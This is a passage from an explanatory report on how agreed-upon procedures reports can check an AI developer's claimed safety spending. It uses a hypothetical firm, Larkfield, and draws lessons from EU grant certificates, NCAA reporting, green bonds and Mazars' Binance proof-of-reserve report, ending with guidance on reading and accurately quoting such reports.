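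The size of this effect varies between companies. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent most of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third on serving customers. Measuring safety against all compute instead of research compute would therefore cut Anthropic's safety percentage by less than half. If the half-year split also held in the July week when Anthropic put safety at about 6% of its research compute, and safety used no compute outside research, safety's share of all compute was between 3% and 6%.

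### A ladder of claims

Someone who hears that an accountant checked Larkfield's safety spending might take this to mean any of six things. The table orders them by how far they go beyond the records.

| Claim | What the findings support | What else the investor would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The records exist | Yes, for the computing log, the 60 team codes and the 12 payments | The payroll register and records of the smaller payments |
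| 2. The sum is right | Yes. The lines add up to $300 million, which is 15.0% of $2.0 billion | The ledger account for each line, to show that the $300 million is part of the $2.0 billion |
| 3. Larkfield followed its stated rule | Partly. Every computing job has a safety tag, but 6 of the 60 people have no listed code, and nobody checked the purpose of the payments | Transfer letters for the six people and the wording of the contracts |
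| *The findings stop here* | | |
| 4. The rule fits the word "safety" | Nothing | A technical assessment of the work, and other developers' definitions |
| 5. The spending was additional | Nothing | Earlier schedules under the same rule, and budget papers from before Larkfield made its claim |
| 6. The spending reduced risk | Nothing | Tests of Larkfield's models and safeguards |

A claim further down the table can be true even if one above it is false. Larkfield's safety work might have reduced risk a great deal even if its staff list was full of errors. But an investor who relies on the report for one of the last three claims is relying on something the practitioner never looked at.

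Larkfield counts any job tagged as safety work, but investors may define safety work differently. One who worries mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks might count tests of a new model's hacking ability but not training that makes a chatbot more polite. Another might count both. The two could agree on every finding and still disagree about how much of the $45 million was safety spending.

*Was the spending additional?* Spending is additional if Larkfield wouldn't have made it anyway. If a large customer insists on tests before signing a contract, Larkfield would probably pay for them even if it had promised nothing about safety. Relabelling can also make spending appear to rise. At the average cost per person, moving 100 product engineers into a listed team would add $30 million to the staff line, even if their work stayed the same.

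Growth makes the comparison with earlier years harder. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At a company growing that fast, safety spending can rise steeply without becoming a higher priority. Suppose Larkfield spent $100 million on safety the year before, out of $500 million of research and development. Its safety spending then tripled to $300 million, while safety's share of research and development fell from 20% to 15%. Larkfield could advertise the tripling and a critic could point to the falling share, and both would be right. Neither figure shows what Larkfield would have spent without its commitment to safety, and an accountant has no record of that to inspect.

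The findings don't show whether the spending reduced risk. A $2 million grant might uncover a flaw that matters more than anything the other $298 million paid for, or the whole $300 million might go into methods that fail on the next model. Larkfield also spent $1.7 billion on other research and development, and if that work added more risk than the safety work removed, the overall risk went up. To find out, the investor would need people who can test Larkfield's models with and without the safeguards that the money paid for.

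## What research grants and similar schemes show about checking spending by purpose

Larkfield decided what counted as safety spending and then hired the firm that checked it. Research funders, by contrast, set the rules on which costs count before they hand over any money, and they can take the money back if a recipient breaks the rules. The European Union's research programmes combine such rules with agreed-upon procedures. The EU's own auditors separately recheck a sample of claims, so outsiders can see how many errors were missed the first time.

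### The European Union's certificate

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027 and the successor to Horizon 2020. Many of its grants reimburse actual costs, so the recipient submits a financial statement of what it spent. Under the standard agreement, a participant whose requested EU funding reaches €430,000 must also provide a certificate on the financial statement from an outside accountant, due with the final payment.

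Some costs count toward that threshold even though the practitioner never checks them. GOV.SI's *The Certificate on Financial Statements (CFS) in Horizon Europe* (2024), a set of slides from the Slovenian government, lists flat rates, lump sums and most unit costs in this group. The main example is overheads, for which Horizon Europe pays a flat 25% on top of most direct costs. This avoids disputes over how much of the rent belongs to a project.

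The certificate is an agreed-upon procedures report under ISRS 4400, and the EU's template states that it is not an assurance engagement. Version 2.2 of the template, dated March 2025, appears in the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *Assessment of eligible costs and desk check control* (2026), which invites accountants to bid for such a job. Recipients can publish the results, as the Union of European Federalists, a campaign group with a grant from another EU programme, did in its *Report on certificate on the financial statement* (2025). That report has the same wording on assurance.

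The recipient chooses the practitioner, who may be its usual auditor, and can charge the fee to the grant. But the template requires the practitioner to be independent, which ISRS 4400 does not. It also bars the practitioner from changing the checklist, so the recipient can't negotiate the removal of a check it dislikes.

For each check, the template provides a standard finding, such as "The employees were charged under the correct category", and the practitioner answers yes, no or not applicable. The practitioner answers "no" if they couldn't confirm the finding or couldn't perform the check, for instance because data were missing. If a recipient has lost its records, the practitioner therefore reports an exception rather than leaving the check out of the report. The practitioner must also give the amounts affected.

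### How the template checks staff time

The practitioner selects 10% of the people on the claim at random, with a minimum of 10, or everyone if there are fewer than 10. For each employee they inspect the contract, the time records, and payslips with proof of at least two salary payments a year. They then recalculate the cost:

- maximum days = 215 ÷ 12 × months employed × share of full-time hours
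- daily rate = actual staff cost for those months ÷ maximum days
- cost charged = daily rate × days worked on the project

A full-time researcher who costs €86,000 a year has a daily rate of €86,000 ÷ 215 = €400. If the researcher recorded 100 days on the project, the recipient may charge €40,000. The recipient counts the days from monthly declarations that the researcher and a supervisor sign, or from another reliable time-recording system.

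This goes further than the team codes in Larkfield's report because it divides one person's time between projects. But if a researcher spent 60 days on the project and declared 100, and the supervisor signed, the calculation would show no error and the EU would overpay by €16,000.

The sample size also limits what the practitioner can find. If a recipient charges for 100 people and the costs of five are wrong, a random sample of 10 has about a 58% chance of including none of the five. The practitioner would then report no exceptions, even after following the template exactly.

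### How the template checks purpose

Every cost in the sample must have "a direct link between the cost and the action activities", where "action" is the EU's word for the funded project. The accounting system or other documents must show this link. The first annex to the grant agreement describes the activities, and the recipient and the EU agree on that description before the work starts. The practitioner therefore checks whether each cost matches the signed description and doesn't have to decide what counts as research.

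The practitioner also samples 10% of subcontracts, again with a minimum of 10, and checks that they were planned in the annex or that the recipient used a simplified approval procedure. They then trace the costs to bank statements and look at how the recipient chose the subcontractor.

The template replaces several vague words with numbers. "Excessive" spending means paying 25% more than market rates or the recipient's usual practice. A consultant's daily rate may be up to 50% above the average for employees doing similar work or 25% above the highest, whichever limit is lower. If the average is €400 and the highest is €520, the limits are €600 and €650, so €600 applies.

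Elsewhere the EU asks for more than facts. One standard finding is that subcontracts gave "best value for money". Another is that "nothing came to our attention that could indicate a potential conflict of interest", which reads like limited assurance and is hard to reconcile with ISRS 4400.

The Dutch accountants' institute (NBA) objected to parts of the 2023 version of the template in its *Memo technical objections CFS model* (2023). Its *Voorbeeld van aanpassingen in een Horizon Europe rapportage* shows the changes it advises members to make, even though the EU tells practitioners not to make any. A funder that imposes its own procedures gets comparable reports, but it can also impose wording that a careful practitioner shouldn't sign.

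### How many errors remain

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, does its own checks on research spending. For 2024 it examined 99 research transactions and found quantifiable errors in 26. Its *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) gives ineligible or incorrectly declared staff costs as the main cause. The sample contained 65 projects from Horizon 2020 and 34 from Horizon Europe, which had simpler cost rules. Ufuk Avrupa, a Turkish website about Horizon Europe, nevertheless reports no significant difference in cost eligibility between the two programmes (*European Court of Auditors has published its annual report*, 2025).

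The 26% is the share of transactions with an error, and the share of money affected can be much smaller. If a recipient overcharges €2,000 on a €200,000 claim, the whole transaction counts as having an error, but only 1% of the money is wrong. For the wider budget area that includes research, the Court estimated the error by value at 3.2% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2023, according to *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* in The Brussels Times. The Court treats anything over 2% as material. Its latest annual report puts the rate for the whole EU budget at 3.8% for 2025, up from 3.6%, with the highest rates in regional funding and agriculture (Apelblat, *The devil in the details*, October 2026).

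The Court's opinion doesn't separate claims with certificates from claims without them, so 26% isn't a failure rate for the certificates. Many claims have no certificate because they fall below the threshold or come before the final payment. The Court has established that errors are common in a scheme that uses certificates. Its annual reports from the 2010s contain more direct evidence. They repeatedly describe errors that the Commission, or the auditors hired by recipients, had enough information to catch before the EU paid.

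### Which errors the procedures could catch

An error can go undetected despite a certificate because the practitioner performed a check badly or because none of the checks would have found it. A better firm would fix the first problem, but the second requires better procedures. *Cost Claims* (2022), a presentation by the UK Research Office (UKRO), lists the most common errors that auditors found in Horizon 2020 claims. Science|Business' *Horizon participation still wrapped in red tape, say auditors* describes a more unusual case from the Court's work, in which an institution received a grant although it lacked the right to award doctorates, a basic condition. The table compares these errors, and two hypothetical ones, with the current template.

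| Error | Could the current procedures catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong calculation of working time | Yes, if the person is in the sample. The practitioner recalculates it |
| Estimated pay instead of actual pay | Yes, if the person is in the sample. The practitioner compares the claim with payroll |
| Missing timesheets | Yes, if the person is in the sample |
| Subcontract that the grant agreement didn't plan for | Yes, if the subcontract is in the sample |
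| Cost unrelated to the project | Sometimes. The practitioner can catch it if the documents show no link, but not if someone described the cost misleadingly |
| Signed timesheet with false hours (hypothetical) | Rarely, unless another record contradicts it |
| Any error in an item outside the sample (hypothetical) | No |
| Institution not entitled to the grant | Probably not. The procedures deal with its costs, not its right to apply |

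Most of the errors on the UK Research Office's list are in the first group. They are arithmetic and paperwork mistakes that a competent practitioner should have found if the relevant person or contract was in the sample. So when one turns up in a certified claim, either the practitioner did not sample that item or they missed the error.

Complicated rules are part of the explanation. Agence Europe's *Simplification measures integrated into Horizon 2020 have been successful* reports the Court's 2018 finding that the rules on staff costs were still complex and led to errors. The Court also criticised frequent rule changes. A practitioner who certifies a few grants a year has presumably had as much trouble keeping up with the changes as the recipients have.

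### Recovering money, or no longer counting it

In The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other*, a Commission spokesperson responded to the Court's 2024 report by pointing to substantial efforts to correct errors after payment and recover the money. The two institutions also measure error differently, and Apelblat notes that the Court regards the Commission's estimates as minimum figures. The Commission uses the threat of recovery in its advice to recipients. Its *How to avoid errors when claiming costs in H2020 grants* (2019) mentions having to recover undue payments as one of the burdens that accurate claims would avoid.

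The Commission is also moving away from basing grants on actual costs. Under a lump-sum grant, it fixes the amount before signing and pays for completed packages of work, whatever they cost. It intends to allocate at least half of Horizon Europe's budget this way by the end of the programme. In the next programme, which has a proposed budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, lump sums and other simplified payments would be standard, with actual costs used only as an exception.

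Lump sums remove most of the errors in the table because nobody submits timesheets, but they also remove the certificate. The European Court of Auditors accepts that they may reduce paperwork and focus attention on results, but it wants safeguards against paying for budgeted equipment that the recipient never bought. In its 2022 annual report, it also recommended that the Commission define the work packages more clearly, which the Commission has not fully implemented.

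An AI developer could make a similar switch by promising particular work, such as a named set of tests on every model before release, instead of a sum of money. Outsiders could check that promise more easily, but it wouldn't show how the developer divides its resources, and the developer could meet it with very cheap tests.

### College athletics

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, makes universities in its top division report their athletics revenue and expenses every year. An independent accountant performs agreed-upon procedures on the figures. As with EU research grants, the body that wants the information writes the procedures.

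For coaches' pay, the accountant compares the terms of a sample of contracts with the pay in the university's books. The sample must include contracts from football and men's and women's basketball. For scholarships, the accountant compares a sample of athletes' awards with their student accounts. Categories below 4% of the total need no procedures.

Two of the NCAA's rules would be useful for safety spending. The university's president, or an administrator from outside the athletics department, selects the accountant, so the department doesn't choose who checks its spending. The university also has to include money that outside groups, such as supporters' clubs, spend on behalf of its teams. A similar rule for AI developers would settle in advance whether to count a related organization's money, which OpenAI left unclear when it cited its foundation's $25 billion in an answer about its own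 safety work.

Athletics spending is easier to classify than safety spending, though. Few people would dispute that a football coach's salary belongs under athletics.

### Green bonds

A green bond is a loan from investors that the borrower promises to spend on environmental projects. The borrower usually writes its own list of eligible projects, so green bonds are the closest of these cases to a developer's safety spending schedule.

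The Green Bond Principles, a voluntary code that most of the market follows, recommend an outside check on where the money went but let the borrower choose the type of check. Some borrowers commission agreed-upon procedures and many others buy limited assurance, so readers have to look at each report's title to see which they are getting. In a procedures report, the practitioner would typically compare the funded projects with the borrower's list, trace the payments to the ledger and recalculate the unspent balance. The borrower's list determines whether a project such as a more efficient gas boiler counts as "green".

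Even here, investors have two protections that readers of a safety figure lack. The borrower normally publishes its list before it sells the bond, and often pays another firm for an opinion on it. The bond also raises a fixed sum, so if a borrower raises €500 million and has spent €320 million on eligible projects, it must still have the other €180 million. A safety total isn't tied to a fixed sum, so a developer can enlarge it just by adding costs.

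Since December 2024, borrowers that want the EU's official green bond label have had to spend most of the money they raise on activities that meet criteria in EU law, and an external reviewer assesses how they allocated it. This review is not an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and it became possible because lawmakers had first defined which activities count as green.

### Who defines the category

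| | EU research grant | College athletics | Green bond | Developer's safety figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who defines what counts | The EU, before the work | The NCAA | Usually the borrower, before the sale | The developer, possibly after spending the money |
| Who writes the procedures | The EU | The NCAA | The borrower and the practitioner | The developer and the practitioner |
| What can happen after a bad finding | The EU recovers money | The NCAA can enforce its membership rules | Investors can sell, but usually can't demand repayment | Nothing, unless a contract provides for it |

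For broad purposes, the contrast in the first row is smaller than it looks. The EU defines each project closely, but it also wants its budget to serve aims that cut across many projects, such as climate, biodiversity and gender equality. The European Court of Auditors says that neither the Commission nor the member states have comprehensive and reliable data on how much is spent on these aims. Safety at an AI developer is more like climate in the EU budget than like a single research project, because it runs through everything the organisation does, so even accurate timesheets won't produce a good total.

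A developer could get closer to the project model by publishing a short description of each safety project at the start of the year. The practitioner would then look for a documented link between each cost and one of those descriptions, as the EU's template requires. Research changes direction, so the developer would need to be able to add projects during the year and date each addition. The developer could then no longer decide in December that a product run from March had been safety work, though the descriptions wouldn't show that the listed projects were really safety work.

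The EU's ban on double funding, which normally stops a recipient from charging the same cost to two grants, would also be a useful model. An AI developer might count one security team toward a safety pledge, a promise to a government and a commitment to customers. The procedures could require a list, for each cost, of every public commitment the developer has counted it toward.

The missing penalty is harder to supply, because readers of a press release haven't paid any money that they could ask to have returned. But Larkfield's investor could use the investment agreement to require Larkfield to correct its published figure, or pay the shortfall to outside safety researchers, if exceptions exceed a set amount.

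The investor should also ask for a second check of the records, which procedures reports rarely come with. Outsiders know how common errors are in EU research claims only because the Court goes back to the records after the recipients have been paid. If a different firm repeated the checks on a random tenth of Larkfield's items each year, the investor would learn how often the first firm missed something.

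## How readers take the report for assurance, and how to read and quote it correctly

Larkfield's investor can work through the findings line by line and ask for more records. Most other people would learn of the report from a press release or a headline. In December 2022, a procedures report on a cryptocurrency exchange made international news. Within nine days, the accounting firm had taken it offline and stopped issuing such reports, citing how the public understood them.

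### Mazars' report on Binance

Binance is the largest exchange on which people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. Its rival FTX collapsed in November 2022 with at least $8 billion of customers' money missing, and customers of other exchanges wanted evidence that their own coins were safe. Binance hired the South African arm of Mazars, an international accounting firm, which issued its report on 7 December.

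Mazars' *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022) is an agreed-upon procedures report under ISRS 4400. It covers only bitcoin, including tokens that represent bitcoin on other networks, as of the end of 22 November 2022. Binance's management acknowledged that the ten procedures suited the purpose. No independence requirements applied.

Mazars looked up the balances of Binance's listed addresses on the public blockchains and compared them with Binance's own records. To check that Binance controlled an address, it could tell management to move a set amount at a set time and watch for the transfer. For some addresses it relied only on labels from public websites, which don't show who holds the keys. It then watched Binance's staff extract customer balances from the company's database, and calculated two ratios:

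- bitcoin held ÷ bitcoin owed to customers = 582,486 ÷ 597,602 = 97%
- bitcoin held ÷ bitcoin owed, minus bitcoin lent to customers = 582,486 ÷ 575,742 = 101%

The 101% figure leaves out 21,860 bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers who pledged other coins as security. This method is defensible, but it depends on what the pledged coins were worth. Mazars obtained a list of those coins from management but reported no totals from it.

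Mazars also reported that it found no differences above 1% between Binance's records and the blockchains. It would therefore not have reported a shortfall of just under 1%, which would have been about 5,800 bitcoin, or roughly $94 million at the time. A shortfall that size would have used up most of the margin above 100%.

Most of the required disclaimers are on the first page of Mazars's report on Binance, but some other wording undermines them. Mazars wrote that it had "ensured" that the database scripts were designed to extract a complete and accurate list, and the IAASB lists "we have ensured" among phrases that imply assurance. One procedure required Mazars to "conclude" whether Binance's bitcoin was collateralized. Mazars also gave "reassurance" as part of the purpose and titled the document a proof of reserve report, although ISRS 4400 requires a title that clearly identifies an agreed-upon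 procedures report.

### From findings to headlines

Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, tweeted "Audited proof of reserves", according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*. The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) reported that Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. Kitco's *Binance users' Bitcoin accounts are 101% collateralized with BTC* (2022) quoted the disclaimers at length but omitted them from its headline.

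Two months later, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) still called the report an audit, and said the result meant that Binance's assets exceeded its debt. Mazars had compared Binance's holdings of one coin with what it owed customers in that coin, and hadn't looked at the company's other debts. The Deep Dive, a Canadian news site, got it right by looking up ISRS 4400 and quoting the paragraph that rules out assurance.

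Critics also read too much into the report. Jesse Powell, a cofounder of the rival exchange Kraken, said Binance had practically admitted to being insolvent. The 97% ratio can't show insolvency because it leaves out the collateral for the loans and everything Binance owned besides bitcoin. Blockworks reported 575,742 bitcoin as Binance's assets, but that was the reduced figure for what Binance owed.

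On 16 December Mazars paused this work for all its cryptocurrency clients. Yasmin and Wilson, reporting for Reuters, quoted its concern about "the way these reports are understood by the public" and said it had deleted the webpage with the report. The deletion made the disclaimers harder to find, while the headlines stayed online. According to NPR (2022), customers had withdrawn $6 billion from Binance between Monday and Wednesday of that week. The report probably had little to do with the withdrawals, because police had just arrested FTX's founder and the press was covering a government investigation of Binance.

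In March 2023, staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports*. The warning applies to all proof of reserve reports, and its paragraph on agreed-upon procedures stresses that the company's management determines the checks. Readers can't tell from these reports whether a company borrowed the coins for the day of the check or lent them out the day after. Management can also decide whether to publish the results and in how much detail.

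PCAOB staff warned that such reports likely leave out what the company owes, but this fits Mazars' report poorly because it covered bitcoin owed to customers. But the report had no procedure on borrowing. Larkfield's staff check has a similar weakness, because a developer could move people into safety teams just before the year-end date on which the practitioner looks up their codes.

### Accountants who call it assurance

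Accounting firms sometimes make the same mistake in their own marketing. KPM's *Using Agreed-Upon Procedures To Target Specific Items Of Concern*, a page on the American firm's website, says these engagements provide "limited assurance on a specific aspect" of an organisation's information. Yeo and Yeo's *Using Agreed-Upon Procedures to Target Specific Items of Concern* contains the same sentence. The two pages are nearly identical, so it is more likely that the firms used the same marketing copy than that they made the mistake independently.

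A review gives limited assurance. ISRS 4400 states that an agreed-upon procedures engagement is "not an audit, review or other assurance engagement", and AT 201, the PCAOB standard, also rules out an opinion or negative assurance. Both firms later say that accountants issue no formal opinions in this work and act as fact finders, but a client who reads only the first paragraph will get the wrong idea.

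Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* is closer to the subject of safety spending because it advertises agreed-upon procedures reports on AI systems under AT-C 215. The firm correctly distinguishes these reports from opinions and certifications. But it also promises in its key points that "independent assurance" will help clients close sales, and says in its closing section that the future of trust in AI is independent assurance. A developer's press office could easily copy that language and believe it was being careful, because the wording came from accountants.

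A firm can easily describe the service accurately and still sell it. *A Wise Choice*, from another American firm, SVA, presents agreed-upon procedures engagements as a flexible, cheaper alternative to an audit and lists "no assurance" among the drawbacks.

### Experiments on readers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers understand agreed-upon procedures reports. Several have tested whether readers can tell other kinds of accountants' reports apart, which is indirect evidence.

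In the most detailed of these, *Managing Expectations* (2025), Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for ordinary investors and 110 experienced auditors for comparison. Everyone read a fictional manufacturer's statement about its water use, along with an accountant's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated their confidence in the statement on 11-point scales.

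The students trusted the statement less when it had only limited assurance, but they still trusted it more than the auditors did. Under reasonable assurance, the groups did not differ significantly. Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, because participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before they gave their ratings.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the test of whether the gap was wider under limited assurance gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.042, and a two-tailed test would miss the usual 5% cutoff. Bhaskar and colleagues also treat the auditors' confidence as a benchmark, not as the correct answer.

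*Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) describes an experiment that bears more directly on procedures reports. Participants read versions of an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions that differed in the procedures described, the wording of the conclusion, and the label for the type of engagement. Readers' confidence did not differ significantly between versions that included a procedure considered essential for reasonable assurance and versions that expressly said the accountant had not performed it. A positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each raised confidence.

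That is discouraging, because a procedures report depends on readers studying the list of checks. A null result gives no reason to expect that readers will notice a missing check, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the list.

Another experiment, *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?*, compared no report with a compilation, a review and an audit. In a compilation, an accountant helps prepare financial statements but gives no assurance. Investors saw less risk at each step from no report to an audit, though the amounts they were willing to invest didn't change. If the drop in perceived risk between no report and a compilation holds when tested separately, an accountant's involvement can make an investment look safer even without assurance.

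It is hard to predict from these experiments how people would read Larkfield's report. The report has no conclusion to misread, which might help, but readers might treat a column of clean findings as a conclusion. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by showing people Larkfield's schedule with no report, with a procedures report or with a review report, and asking them how likely the $300 million figure is to be right.

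### Where the misreading starts

Most people know accounting firms from audits, so they may assume that any report with a firm's name on it is some sort of audit. NPR described Mazars' work for Binance as a stamp of credibility from a reputable outside company. The firm's name is a good reason to believe that it performed the listed checks and reported the results honestly, but not that anything it didn't check is true.

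Readers can also easily mistake "no exceptions" for "correct". Larkfield's 12 large payments had no exceptions, but nobody checked what they were for. What the phrase means depends on the procedure and on any threshold, such as Mazars' 1%.

A press release can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Larkfield could open with its $300 million total and mention in the next sentence that an accounting firm had performed procedures on its schedule. Readers would naturally take this to mean that the firm had verified the figure, although the practitioner checked only the arithmetic of the total. Practitioners can make this harder by stating what the report doesn't cover. The IAASB gives the example of a report on a company's inventory and unpaid customer bills, in which the practitioner states that the report doesn't cover the financial statements as a whole.

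The report may also reach people it wasn't written for. Larkfield's investor might not have needed a procedure on pay because it had seen the payroll during its own checks before investing. A journalist who gets hold of the report wouldn't know that. But writing for the public doesn't solve the problem by itself. Mazars prepared its report for Binance's customers, and people still misread it.

### Warnings

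ISRS 4400 and AT-C 215 rely heavily on warnings, but the Binance case suggests that warnings have little effect. The first page of Mazars' report included the required statement that the work was not assurance, and Zhao still called it audited. In a study by Bhaskar and colleagues, students answered questions about the wording of the report and still had more confidence than the auditors.

More specific warnings might work better. A reader of Larkfield's report learns more from "The practitioner did not compare staff pay with payroll" than from the standard sentence about additional procedures. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues' result casts doubt on this approach, because their readers didn't react significantly even when the report expressly ruled out an important procedure. A specific warning would still give careful journalists and analysts something to quote, though it may achieve nothing more.

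If the practitioner adds a summary of findings, ISRS 4400 requires the summary to be clear and not misleading, and the report must say that reading the summary is no substitute for reading the full report. These requirements don't apply to a summary that the developer writes for its own website, which far more people would read.

### Restricting the report or publishing it

Restricting the report to its intended users can keep it away from people likely to misunderstand it, but how well this works depends partly on local law. The IAASB notes that some jurisdictions let a practitioner restrict who may use a report but not who may receive it, and others allow the reverse.

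Restricting who can read the report also withholds useful facts. The public wouldn't learn that a quarter of Larkfield's safety compute went to jobs also tagged "product release", or that 6 of the 60 people checked had no listed team code. When the IAASB was considering changes to the standard, KPMG argued that these engagements let users "derive some comfort" from checks on information that doesn't meet the preconditions for assurance. Safety spending doesn't meet those preconditions, so without a published procedures report there may be no outside check.

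The Binance case gives a reason to publish these reports. Critics could point to the 97% ratio and the single date because the report was public. If Mazars had restricted it and Binance had announced only that its reserves were 101% collateralized, critics would have had much less to criticise.

The worst arrangement is for a developer to advertise a restricted report, because the public then hears the firm's name and the favourable result without the procedures, the exceptions or the disclaimers. A developer should either publish the whole report, including its list of safety codes, or not mention it in public.

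### Controlling how the developer cites it

The accounting firm can limit how its client describes the work. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, a July 2023 statement, the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested that firms write such limits into their contracts. A firm could bar the client from describing the work in ways that suggest assurance, and from making misleading references to an "audit" or to PCAOB standards.

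If a firm learns that a client has misled the public about the firm's work, the chief accountant regards it as best practice to consider a "noisy withdrawal", which means publicly cutting ties with the client or, if that isn't enough, informing the regulator. The client's false description could also expose the firm itself to liability under securities fraud law.

The statement has no legal force and is about cryptocurrency, but its advice would suit a safety spending report. The engagement letter could let Larkfield name the firm only in wording the firm has approved, next to a link to the full report. It could also ban the words "audited", "verified", "certified" and "assured", and allow the firm to publish a correction if Larkfield breaks these terms. A clause like this would have covered Zhao's tweet.

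It wouldn't bind journalists or the developer's admirers. The firm may also be reluctant to enforce it. According to the chief accountant, firms sometimes take limited work from a company that may soon go public, hoping to become its auditor later. Such a firm has a lot to lose from correcting its client in public. Larkfield's investor could reduce the problem by putting the same wording rules in the investment agreement, so enforcement doesn't depend on the firm alone.

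Of these remedies, combining publication of the full report with a clause on how the developer may cite it looks the most useful. The developer's own description would be accurate, and anyone who doubted it could check it against the report, though casual readers still won't study the procedures.

### A reader's checklist

A reader with the full report can start with these questions:

1. *What kind of report is it?* Look for "agreed-upon procedures", ISRS 4400 or AT-C 215, whatever the title or the press release calls it.
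2. *Who hired the firm, and was the firm independent?* Under ISRS 4400 the report must say whether any independence requirements applied.
3. *What was the purpose, and who were the intended users?* If the purpose was to help one investor, there may be gaps that didn't matter to that investor.
4. *Which date or period do the checks cover?* A check on a single day doesn't support a claim about the year.
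5. *Where is the definition?* Find the list of teams, tags or projects that the developer counts as safety. Without it, the total means very little.
6. *What did the practitioner check on each line of the schedule?* Note separately whether they checked the amount and whether they checked the classification. In Larkfield's report, compute had both checks, staff only the second and outside payments only the first.
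7. *How large an error could go unreported?* Look at the thresholds, the size of each sample and who selected the items.
8. *Did anyone check management's explanations for the exceptions?* If not, count the exceptions both with and without them.
9. *Which findings matter even though they aren't exceptions?* Larkfield's jobs with two tags are an example.

Someone with only the press release can't answer most of these questions and should attribute the total to the developer until the full report is available.

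### Quoting the report

An accurate sentence about the report attributes the spending total to the developer, says which items the practitioner compared, and mentions the most important thing that nobody checked. It is longer than the misleading version, which is probably one reason that version spreads.

| Misleading | Accurate | What was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Independent accountants have verified that Larkfield spent $300 million on AI safety." | "Larkfield says it spent $300 million on AI safety. An accounting firm it hired traced the compute costs and the largest outside payments to records, but did not check staff pay and gave no opinion on the total." | The firm verified no total, and ISRS 4400 doesn't by itself require independence |
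| "Accountants found no problems with Larkfield's safety computing." | "Every computing job Larkfield counted had one of its safety tags. Jobs that used a quarter of the chip-hours were also tagged 'product release', and the accountants did not assess what any job was for." | A clean result on tags became a judgment about the work |
| "An audit has exposed 10% of Larkfield's safety staff as fake." | "Accountants looked up 60 of the 300 people on Larkfield's safety staff list. Six had team codes that Larkfield does not count as safety, and the accountants did not check what any of the 60 worked on." | There was no audit, the 10% is a sample result, and a wrong code doesn't show that someone did no safety work |
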